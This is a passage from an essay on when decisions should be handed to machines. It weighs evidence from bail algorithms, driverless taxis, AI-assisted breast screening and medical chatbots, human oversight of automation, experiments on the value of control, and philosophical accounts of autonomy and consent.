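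Courthouse News reported on a later analysis of New York judges by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. The true share may be much higher, but the estimate doesn't show that a program would beat every judge.

### Goals left out of the score

A judge may release a defendant with a high risk score because she thinks that jailing the woman would leave three children without a carer. She may have judged the risk correctly, but researchers who count only missed court dates will record her decision as an error.

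Kleinberg and colleagues tested for some goals of this kind. In their simulation, the program's choices also reduced violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. They could not test for goals on which they had no data, and the court file contains little about what happens to a defendant's job or family.

The measured outcome can also be a poor stand-in for the one that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses programs that learn from arrests to predict danger to the public. If two men behave the same way but the police patrol one man's street much more, he will be arrested more often, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will overrate the danger he poses. Missed court dates are less prone to this problem because courts record them directly, but a man who couldn't get time off work is still counted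 the same as a man who fled the state.

Some people think that predicted risk is the wrong basis for the decision. Julia Dressel, who has studied the accuracy of risk scores, told Yale Scientific that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial because of a prediction. She welcomed New York's 2020 reform, which let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail whatever their risk. If she is right, courts shouldn't be jailing people based on predicted risk, even with the 24.7% improvement found in the simulation.

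### Errors too rare for an average

Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* imagines a machine that decides at least as well as a person 99.99% of the time, and argues that unpredictable failures in the other 0.01% may be a reason not to rely on it. People make more mistakes, but there is usually a limit to how bad a sensible person's mistake will be. A reader replied that people can also turn spiteful without warning, and that the article assumes, without showing, that the machine's failures are worse.

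The worry is justified if such failures are costly enough. Suppose a clerk makes a $100 mistake in 5% of cases, which costs $5 a case on average. A program makes the same mistake in 1% of cases, but in one case in 10,000 it makes a $1 million mistake. Its average cost is $101 a case, about 20 times the clerk's, although it is right about 99% of the time.

If disasters happen in one case in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial with 1,000 cases would include none. In general, if a program gets through n cases without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. To be reasonably confident that disasters happen in fewer than one case in 10,000, someone has to observe about 30,000 cases without one.

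### The older record

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas long before machine learning. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies of forecasts such as who would do well in training or commit another crime. In nearly all of them, a simple statistical rule did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did in 6% to 16%. Many studies found little difference, so people often argued for the formula because it was cheaper.

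Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid later challenged the usual conclusion. They showed each of 400 online volunteers 50 short descriptions of real defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts that the volunteers predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS, a program that American courts use. The paper also reports its own repeat of the experiment. Under the same conditions, which included telling volunteers after every answer whether they were right, the result was nearly the same. Without that feedback, which judges seldom get, algorithms did clearly better.

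### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. As in Moor's imagined case, the passengers cannot take over. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. They had about three of these serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

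Because these trips weren't assigned at random, Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records for the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious crashes.

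Waymo has an interest in the result, and its own researchers wrote *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figure is now 93%, over nearly five times the distance. An error in the human benchmark could persist as the fleet grows, but it would have to be very large to explain a gap this large.

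The average driver is a low standard in one respect, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Someone who would otherwise ride with a careful taxi driver gains less from a driverless car than the 95% suggests. There is also not yet enough evidence about deaths alone, because American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would be expected to have only about three over Waymo's whole distance.

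A good average safety record can hide a particular fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and says the company refused. Asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record.

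The injury record can't settle the complaint, because it leaves out cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone, however close they come to a child. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the software. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. We don't have a rate for human drivers, who also pass school buses. In one incident in January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

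Crash counts also leave out other problems. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at San Francisco intersections during a power cut in December 2025. Fewer injuries make people better off on any of the three accounts of welfare, but whether driverless taxis make people better off overall also depends on how they affect other traffic and people who drive for a living.

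### Breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one with AI support. The program gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, with the program's help in spotting suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

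*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the trial's earlier results. With AI support, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

Selective labels are a problem here too, because doctors don't do a biopsy on a woman whose scan looks clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, dealt with this by waiting to see which women developed cancer before their next screening or within two years. They report 1.55 of these "interval" cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening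 with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

This is strong evidence that AI support finds more cancers with less work, but weaker evidence that it helps women live longer or better. AI support led to 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never, without AI support. Finding a dangerous tumour two years early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her may lead to unnecessary surgery. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

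The results are also specific to one program and one way of using it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions on Norwegian scans. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that let the program dismiss low-scoring scans without a radiologist could not use MASAI to estimate how many cancers would be missed.

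### Language models in medicine

Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. Access to the model hardly raised the doctors' scores, even though it scored 92% by itself.

A follow-up trial was more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to decide how to manage five written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, but they did no better than GPT-4 alone. The trial involved no patients, and because experts had written the marking scheme, the scores measured agreement with experts.

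Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that warned them about possible mistakes as they wrote up a visit. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the model. There was no clear difference between the two groups in whether patients said they felt better. Many primary care complaints clear up anyway, so finding an effect on health would take a very large study or longer follow-up.

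Patients who consult a chatbot by themselves may gain even less. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use. Given the full scenario on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were no better than the control group at judging whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Users often left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored correct suggestions.

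The models in these trials are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Exam scores would not show whether they are, so the newer models have to be tested with the people who will use them.

### Adding a person to the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone.

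When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two tended to improve on what people achieved alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved deciding than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, although few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

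Some algebra helps to explain this. Suppose each decision has two options, and a machine picks the right one in a share a of cases. A supervisor corrects a share c of its wrong decisions and spoils a share s of its right ones. Together they are right in

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

of all cases. This is better than the machine alone only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the machine is right 73% of the time, the supervisor must correct its wrong decisions at 2.7 times the rate at which she spoils its right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19, and at 99% it is 99.

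Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. A supervisor who corrects 40% of its errors and reverses only 4% of its right decisions fixes 20 cases and spoils 38. Although she is ten times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, she raises the number of errors from 50 to 68. But the welfare criterion also counts how serious each error is. If the 20 errors she corrects would have sent people to the wrong operation, and the 38 she introduces each delay someone by ten minutes, she does far more good than harm.

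People who need a machine's help most may be the worst at knowing when to accept it. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* found that how well people detected when a model would be useful was closely tied to how well they forecast. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Training may not solve this, since Sánchez reports that wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had taken a course in using AI.

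### Why supervisors stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person may be too slow to follow what the machine is doing, or may not know enough to tell a strange but correct decision from a mistake. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person can watch for a rare event for only about half an hour.

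Rare errors are harder to see and duller to look for. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search pictures for a target, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. So a program that makes fewer mistakes leaves its supervisor worse at noticing the ones that remain. Long use may also weaken the skills she needs to recognise them.

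Checking can also seem like a waste of time. If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 insurance claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, an inspector works for about 33 hours for every mistake she has a chance to find. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people who supervise reliable systems shift their attention to their other work. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. Neglecting the checks may even be sensible if the mistakes are small, but checking is just as boring when a mistake would make someone lose their home.

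When supervisors do intervene, they may choose the wrong cases. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people became less willing to use a program after watching it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. People may also apply a machine's advice unevenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with a risk score. Adding the score reduced the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%.

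A supervisor's incentives can matter as much as her attention. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received a program's recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright argues that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant is later arrested for something violent. A judge who rejects a harsh recommendation has no such protection, so she may follow it even when she thinks it is wrong.

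Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. European border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The driver of a partly automated car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive properly again. That is too long in most emergencies, but the driver may still be liable for a crash. Wagner adds that legal limits on fully automated decisions may not apply if a person has to approve them, so a firm could avoid the limits by hiring someone to click "accept".

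Human checks can fail even when the machine asks for help. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives investigators' preliminary account of a January incident in Austin. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

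An organisation that relies on supervisors can measure how well they supervise. Airport security services insert images of weapons among the X-rayed bags and count how many the screeners catch. A hospital could likewise estimate c by planting known errors among a program's recommendations, as long as it removed them before they reached a patient. Estimating s is harder when an override hides the outcome of the original decision. If a judge jails a man whom the program would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

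## What do people lose when they no longer choose for themselves?

A person who lets a machine choose for her may lose something even if it chooses well. The delegation formula includes this loss as the value of choosing, but we can't tell from a figure of $50 or $200 what she is losing. A modest saving could make up for the loss if it is only the fun of picking things, but money may be a poor substitute if the loss includes her standing among other adults.

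### Three reasons to value a choice

In his 1986 Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave three reasons why it is often good for people to have what happens to them depend on how they respond to a set of options.

Most obviously, people may get less of what they want when they no longer choose for themselves. Scanlon, for example, usually enjoys his dinner more if he picks it from the menu himself. He called this benefit the predictive or instrumental value of choice. It is low if he is drunk, knows little about the cuisine or is trying to impress his companions with his French. It also depends on who else could choose for him. In an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may eat better if one of them orders.

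Choice can also have what Scanlon called demonstrative value, when the result expresses something about the person who chose it. He wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would have been better at picking something she liked. Sometimes this value is negative. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, Scanlon might prefer not to decide between them, because people could read his choice as a verdict on the candidates' merits or on what he owed his friend.

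The last reason concerns a person's standing. When competent people normally make a certain kind of choice for themselves, someone who doesn't get to make it may seem incompetent. Scanlon said that choosing has symbolic value in such cases. He might order his own dinner, even if it meant eating a worse one, to avoid admitting in public how little he knew about food.

The error comparison in the delegation formula already includes predictive value, so the value of choosing should include only what a person gains from the choice itself, such as the demonstrative and symbolic reasons. Scanlon did not claim that his list of reasons was complete. Some people, for example, enjoy an afternoon of looking in shop windows, whatever it shows about them.

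### A gift, a career and a vote

If a program could predict perfectly which option a person would be happiest to have, nobody would need to choose in order to get what they want, so the predictive reason for choosing would disappear. Whether the other two reasons remain depends on the decision.

A husband asks the program for an anniversary present, and it orders the necklace he would have picked after a week of looking. Scanlon wanted his own present to his wife to show that he had given it time, remembered what she liked and used some imagination. The program can reproduce the husband's taste, but the necklace can't show that he gave the present any attention, because he didn't. If he hid the program's part in it, his wife might be just as pleased, but the present would only seem to express his care, which is not what he wanted. The symbolic reason hardly matters here, since people who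 ask for help with presents don't usually look incompetent.

Scanlon felt more strongly about choosing a career, where to work and how to live. Suppose the program predicts that a student would be happiest as a vet. If she enrols only because of this prediction, she may love the work and still have no better reason for having become a vet than that a program predicted she would like it. She can avoid this by consulting the program rather than delegating to it, which means considering whether the prediction fits what she cares about before she decides.

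People also probably don't always have a preference to predict. The student might come to care about animals while working on a farm, or about languages while living abroad, and be equally happy as a vet in the first case or a translator in the second. Even a perfect prediction would then be a tie, and somebody would still have to choose.

The symbolic value of choosing a career, in Scanlon's sense, depends on whether people normally make that choice for themselves. If the state let most adults choose but assigned this student to veterinary school, it would imply that she was less competent than they were. Assigning everyone a career would not imply this. A universal scheme could therefore be less insulting than a selective one, although it would take away many more choices. This seems to me a reason not to rest the whole case for choosing on symbolic value.

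If the program predicted every citizen's vote and declared a winner without an election, each citizen would lose very little influence, since one vote almost never decides a national election. She would also lose a chance to take a side, although in a secret ballot only she knows which side she took. The symbolic loss would be greater, because an equal vote marks each adult as competent to take part in governing. Unlike with careers, replacing everyone's choice wouldn't remove the problem. No citizen would rank below another, but none of them would authorise the government, since software would only estimate what they would have authorised.

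There is also a practical reason to keep elections. Citizens need some way to check the result, even if the program predicting their votes is perfect. Observers can recount ballots, but the only sure way to check a prediction of how millions of people would vote is to let them vote.

### What people pay to keep control

Someone may refuse to delegate because she values control or because she thinks she will do better than the delegate. Experiments that put a price on control have to separate these motives.

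*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) did this with a quiz. According to the paper's 2012 draft, each participant briefly looked at ten questions from her own quiz and ten from a partner's, and estimated the chance that each of them would answer correctly. Then she chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if she got a particular question right and one that paid $20 if her partner got a different question right. She didn't know about the bets when she made her estimates, so she had no reason to adjust them to justify betting on herself. Because both bets paid the same amount, her attitude to risk didn't matter either.

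Suppose she gives herself a 40% chance and her partner a 45% chance. If she bets on herself, she gives up 5% of $20, or $1, by her own estimate. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, given their estimates. Owens and colleagues found that they did so in 64.9%. On average, participants were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to rely on themselves, or between $0.62 and $1.19 according to the draft.

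Participants differed widely around the average. In the 2012 draft, the most common premium was zero, but more than a quarter of participants would pay for control, and some would pay to avoid it. Owens and colleagues suspected that the true premium was higher than the one they measured, because the screen reminded people of their estimates just before each choice. People bet on themselves more often in a version without estimates, but that version couldn't separate a preference for control from overconfidence, so it is weak evidence for a higher premium.

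The quiz also measures something slightly different from the wish to choose, because a participant who bets on herself is relying on her own performance, whereas someone who picks her own pension is relying on her judgement about which fund will do well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to decide for its own sake.

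In one experiment, a "principal" can run a risky project herself or give an "agent" the right to run it. Whoever has control picks the project and chooses and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. The principal states what she would do if she kept control and the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. If he intends to make at least that much effort, he gets control. At exactly that level, she should therefore be indifferent between keeping control and handing it over.

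The payoffs in the table come from one game in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, for which Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan. The principal would make an effort of 50 if she were in charge.

| Who decides | Chance of success | Principal's payoff if it succeeds | Principal's payoff if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, effort 50 | 50% | 195 | 75 | 135 |
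| Agent, effort 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| Agent, effort 60 | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

If she cared only about her average payoff, she would accept any agent whose effort was at least 39. If she demands 60 instead, she turns down agents who would earn her more than she would earn by keeping control. Control then seems to be worth 154 − 135 = 19 points to her, or about 14% of what she expects to earn by keeping it.

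She might have other reasons for demanding 60, such as a dislike of some risks or a concern for what the agent earns. To allow for these, the researchers use her answers to build two lotteries. One copies the chances and payoffs of keeping control, and the other copies those of delegating, including what a second participant receives. They don't tell her where the lotteries came from. She states the smallest guaranteed payment she would take instead of each one. Her answers made her indifferent between keeping control and delegating, so if control had no value for her, she should value the two lotteries equally. If she values the delegation lottery more, the difference measures what control was worth to her. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond what those rights helped them earn.

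### When the delegate is a machine

People might want control because they dislike being subject to someone else's decisions, or because they enjoy power over others. If so, they should mind giving up control less when the delegate is a machine. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with three versions of an experiment. In the first, the delegate was a person. In the second, it was a computer program and nobody else was involved, so participants could neither escape another person's interference nor exercise power over anyone. In the third, the program's decisions also affected another person, who made no decisions.

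Ferreira and colleagues found that participants in both countries valued control, and that the only significant motive was self-reliance, a wish to carry out one's own decision. If this is right, replacing a human delegate with a machine doesn't remove the loss, because the person's own decision still doesn't take effect. But Ferreira and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, did find a desire for independence from others.

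Unlike a modern AI system, the program in the experiment also picked its effort at random, and the principals knew this. Their minimum still protected them from too little effort, but they had no reason to admire the program's judgement or believe it understood them.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) studied choices closer to those people now face. In two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants could delegate to an AI agent or a human one. They used both too little, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, but were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is a general preference for making one's own decisions. A company would not address that preference by publishing its software's accuracy figures.

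In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, people who preferred an adviser to a delegate said they valued staying in control, while those who preferred the delegate liked being spared the mental effort. The study links the first group's answers to a psychological need for autonomy, but this is an after-the-fact interpretation because the study didn't measure such needs. "Control" might also mean being able to stop the software from making a bad deal, which is a concern about results.

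### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one scenario from each area. Their main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

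Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine scored 1.95, creative work 1.93, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Of the 2,601 answers, 16% were for the AI doing none of the task, 15% were for it doing all of it, and most were somewhere in between.

These results only partly fit Scanlon's reasons. Writing to a friend seems like a good way to express oneself, yet a quarter of the answers about communication favored full automation. This may be because the category also covers translation and scheduling appointments. Each scenario got fewer than 60 answers on average, too few for firm conclusions about particular tasks.

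People also rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the task. Those who worried more wanted less automation. After adjusting for trust, expected savings, area of life and other factors, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with a preference for automation 0.077 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The predicted preference is therefore about 0.3 points lower for someone extremely worried than for someone not worried at all. An equally large increase in trust raises it by about 1.9 points. In a second analysis that treated the answers as ranked categories, each extra point of worry went with about 20% lower odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

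So fulfilment seems to matter, but much less than whether people trust the AI to do the job. Wheeler and colleagues call this fulfilment the experiential value of human involvement. Much of it may come from doing something rather than choosing it. A man who loves cooking might be glad to have a program pick the recipe, and a woman who hates cooking might still want to decide what her children eat. The survey asked about whole tasks, so it can't separate the value of doing from the value of choosing.

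Respondents also rated how much each task affected their long-term well-being or identity. These ratings did not predict how much they wanted to automate the task once the other factors were taken into account, which does not fit easily with the idea that people guard the decisions that shape who they are. The question about fulfilment may have already captured the effect. People may also want the most competent party to make decisions with lasting consequences, which would counteract any wish to make those decisions themselves.

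When asked how the AI should do a task, many respondents wanted it both to help them and to act on its own. One wanted it to find times for an appointment but ask before confirming. Wheeler and colleagues see a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which people delegate the work but keep the important decisions. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other control. Others may have taken such control for granted, but the figure is too low to show that most users want a veto.

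Wheeler and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought was technically necessary. Both studies found that many people want AI to do part of a task. But workers' wages may depend on staying involved, which gives them a reason that a holidaymaker booking a flight doesn't have. Their answers may therefore reflect concern about their jobs more than the value of choosing.

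Attitudes may also have changed with the technology. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed people about 100 tasks before today's language models existed. On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of them, though the averages are rough because each task got only about ten answers, split between two versions of the survey. The tasks people disagreed about most included cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner. As in the later survey, trust was the best predictor of willingness to delegate. People who found a task interesting or meaningful were slightly less willing to delegate it, but the link was not statistically significant.

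### From preferences to welfare

Surveys of this kind record what people expect to want from systems they mostly haven't used. Someone who says she would never let an AI answer her messages may change her mind after a month with one. She may also be keen to automate her finances, then find that she misses knowing where her money goes. Wheeler and colleagues point out that their respondents were unusually familiar with AI, so other people might answer differently. The survey also doesn't show that worry about fulfilment causes people to reject automation. An existing dislike of AI might lead people both to reject it and to expect it to make life dull.

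Choices with real money at stake are better evidence of what people want, but they don't show that people are better off. If a participant gives up $1 to bet on herself, a desire theorist can say that she got something she wanted more than the dollar. A hedonist would ask whether she enjoyed the experiment more, which the researchers' method doesn't measure. Owens and colleagues argue in their draft that people who lose money through overconfidence have plainly made a mistake, but that it isn't clear that those who lose it because they like control are worse off.

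Applying the premiums to larger decisions is also risky. Few people would reveal much about themselves by betting on a logic puzzle, and the reasons Scanlon gave are much stronger for a career. A person might pay a dollar to rely on herself in a quiz and refuse any sum to let a program choose her husband. She might also pay to have someone else choose her electricity tariff.

Even if we knew exactly what people want, that would not settle whether a machine may decide for them. If 90% of patients are happy to let software choose their treatment, the other 10% may still have a claim to choose their own. Whether they do depends partly on why autonomy matters.

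### Something to weigh, or a limit?

According to some objective list theories, autonomy is part of welfare, so enough of the other good things in a life can make up for having less of it.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds this view into economics. The first welfare theorem holds that, under strict conditions, a competitive market reaches a result from which no Pareto improvement is possible, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The usual version measures welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied and takes the preferences as given. Perrier argues that this won't do once machines choose for people and influence what they want. He writes each person's welfare as

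W(x, r, s),

where x is the goods she has, r is her rights to make decisions, and s is the set of institutions that govern such things as delegation and manipulation. Two people with the same flat and the same income can then have different levels of welfare because one of them chose the flat and the other had it chosen for her.

Perrier gives two reasons for including r and s: satisfying a desire that someone else planted in a person is not as good for her as satisfying one she formed herself, and people value autonomy for its own sake. The theorem still holds in his model only if the market or the institutions properly account for everything that affects autonomy, including any gap between what an AI delegate pursues and what is good for the person it serves.

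Suppose, to simplify, that a tenant's welfare is the value of her flat plus the value of her part in choosing it. If she chooses for herself, she gets 100 for the flat and 40 for choosing it. If a program chooses, she gets 130 for the flat but only 20 for her limited part in the choice, so she is better off with the program, by 150 to 140. If the program's flat were worth 115, her total would be only 135, and she should choose for herself. On this view, better software can always make it better to let the program choose, unless the value of choosing rises too.

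On the other view, autonomy limits how others may pursue someone's welfare. Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, called such limits side constraints. If the tenant has a right to choose where she lives, a housing office may not assign her the better flat against her will merely because the total is higher, even if the flat's value rose by another 10.

The two views also differ on cases that involve more than one person. Suppose an official could force one tenant to use the program and so let two others choose their own flats. This looks like a gain if autonomy is simply a good to promote, but if autonomy is a limit on what the official may do, he may not take away one person's choice to give choices to two others.

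The second view can permit more delegation than the first, because its limit protects people from others and doesn't set how much they should choose for themselves. If a tenant gladly asks a program to find her a flat, nobody has taken her choice away, so the limit doesn't apply. Someone who counts autonomy as part of welfare, as an objective list theorist might, could still think she had made her life worse if she let software choose all her homes, jobs and friends.

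If autonomy is only one good among others, a large enough gain in comfort could justify running a competent adult's life against her will, which many people find unacceptable. If it is an absolute limit, it seems to rule out even trivial interference that saves lives. Scanlon notes that some people resent a brief seat belt warning buzzer, but he thought the loss of choice trivial and was glad of the pressure to buckle up. A defender of limits can reply that the limits protect only important choices, but then she has to say which choices are important. Scanlon's reasons could help her do that.

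Perrier's model also allows for a limit, because it divides rights into those that people can trade and those that the rules assign or protect. It normally holds the second group fixed when comparing outcomes. If the right to choose a home is protected, the comparison excludes any deal in which the tenant loses it in exchange for a better flat. But somebody must first decide on moral grounds which rights deserve that protection, because the economics doesn't determine this.

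Scanlon's position is between the two. He held that legal restrictions on people for their own good are likely to seem justified when the wrong choice would be very bad for them, when they are badly placed to choose well, when the choice expresses little about them, and when people so commonly choose wrongly that the law doesn't mark any group as inferior. A car that brakes by itself before a collision seems to meet all of these conditions. A program that picks people's spouses fails at least the third, even if it would prevent many bad marriages.

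### Choosing not to choose

Handing over a choice can itself be an exercise of autonomy. A novelist who lets a program pay her bills, book her trains and order her groceries has decided that she wants to spend her life on other things. If she made all these decisions herself, she would make more choices but might have less control over the things she cares about. The number of choices someone makes is therefore a poor measure of how far they govern their own life.

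On this reply, autonomy counts both for and against delegating. Suppose the program saves the novelist five hours a week. She gives up some control over her groceries and gains five hours to decide how her book should end. If autonomy is part of her welfare, she may have more autonomy after delegating than before.

She can also express herself through the instructions she gives. If she tells the program to buy from the shop on her street even when it costs more, the shopping still reflects what she values, although she doesn't pick the carrots. Instructions work less well for Scanlon's present. "Find something she'd like, up to $200" expresses very little, and if the husband adds enough detail about his wife to make the present personal, he has done most of the choosing.

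The argument that delegation helps people govern their lives better depends on their using the time it saves for more important choices. Someone who saves five hours and spends them on videos that another program selects may have a pleasant evening, but the argument doesn't apply to that case.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which choices matter. A student might let a program pick her optional courses because they seem unimportant, and so never take the class that would have changed her plans. Small choices add up, too. A man gives up little if a program chooses his dinner on Tuesday, but if it also chooses his books, his walks and which friends he hears from, very little of his week reflects his own taste. Even if he was right to delegate each decision, he may have handed over more of his life than he would have agreed to all at once.

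## When does a person's consent justify handing over a decision?

According to the consent criterion, a machine may decide only where the people affected have validly agreed, and clicking a button isn't always valid agreement. The man who let a program choose his dinner, his books and his walks may or may not have really agreed to hand over so much of his life, depending on what counts as consent.

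### Conditions on a standing permission

Doctors, like software developers, know much more than the people who rely on them, and medical ethics has rules to stop doctors from exploiting this. *The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, proposes adapting those rules to technology. Valid consent has five conditions. In the United States, a doctor must inform the patient of a procedure's risks, benefits and alternatives, and she must be competent to make the decision. Her consent must also be voluntary, it covers only what she agreed to, and she can withdraw it at any point, even during the procedure.

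These conditions are easier to apply to a single operation than to a standing permission, which lets an AI agent keep acting without asking each time. For example, a widow might tell an agent to pay her household bills, answer routine email and cancel anything she doesn't need.

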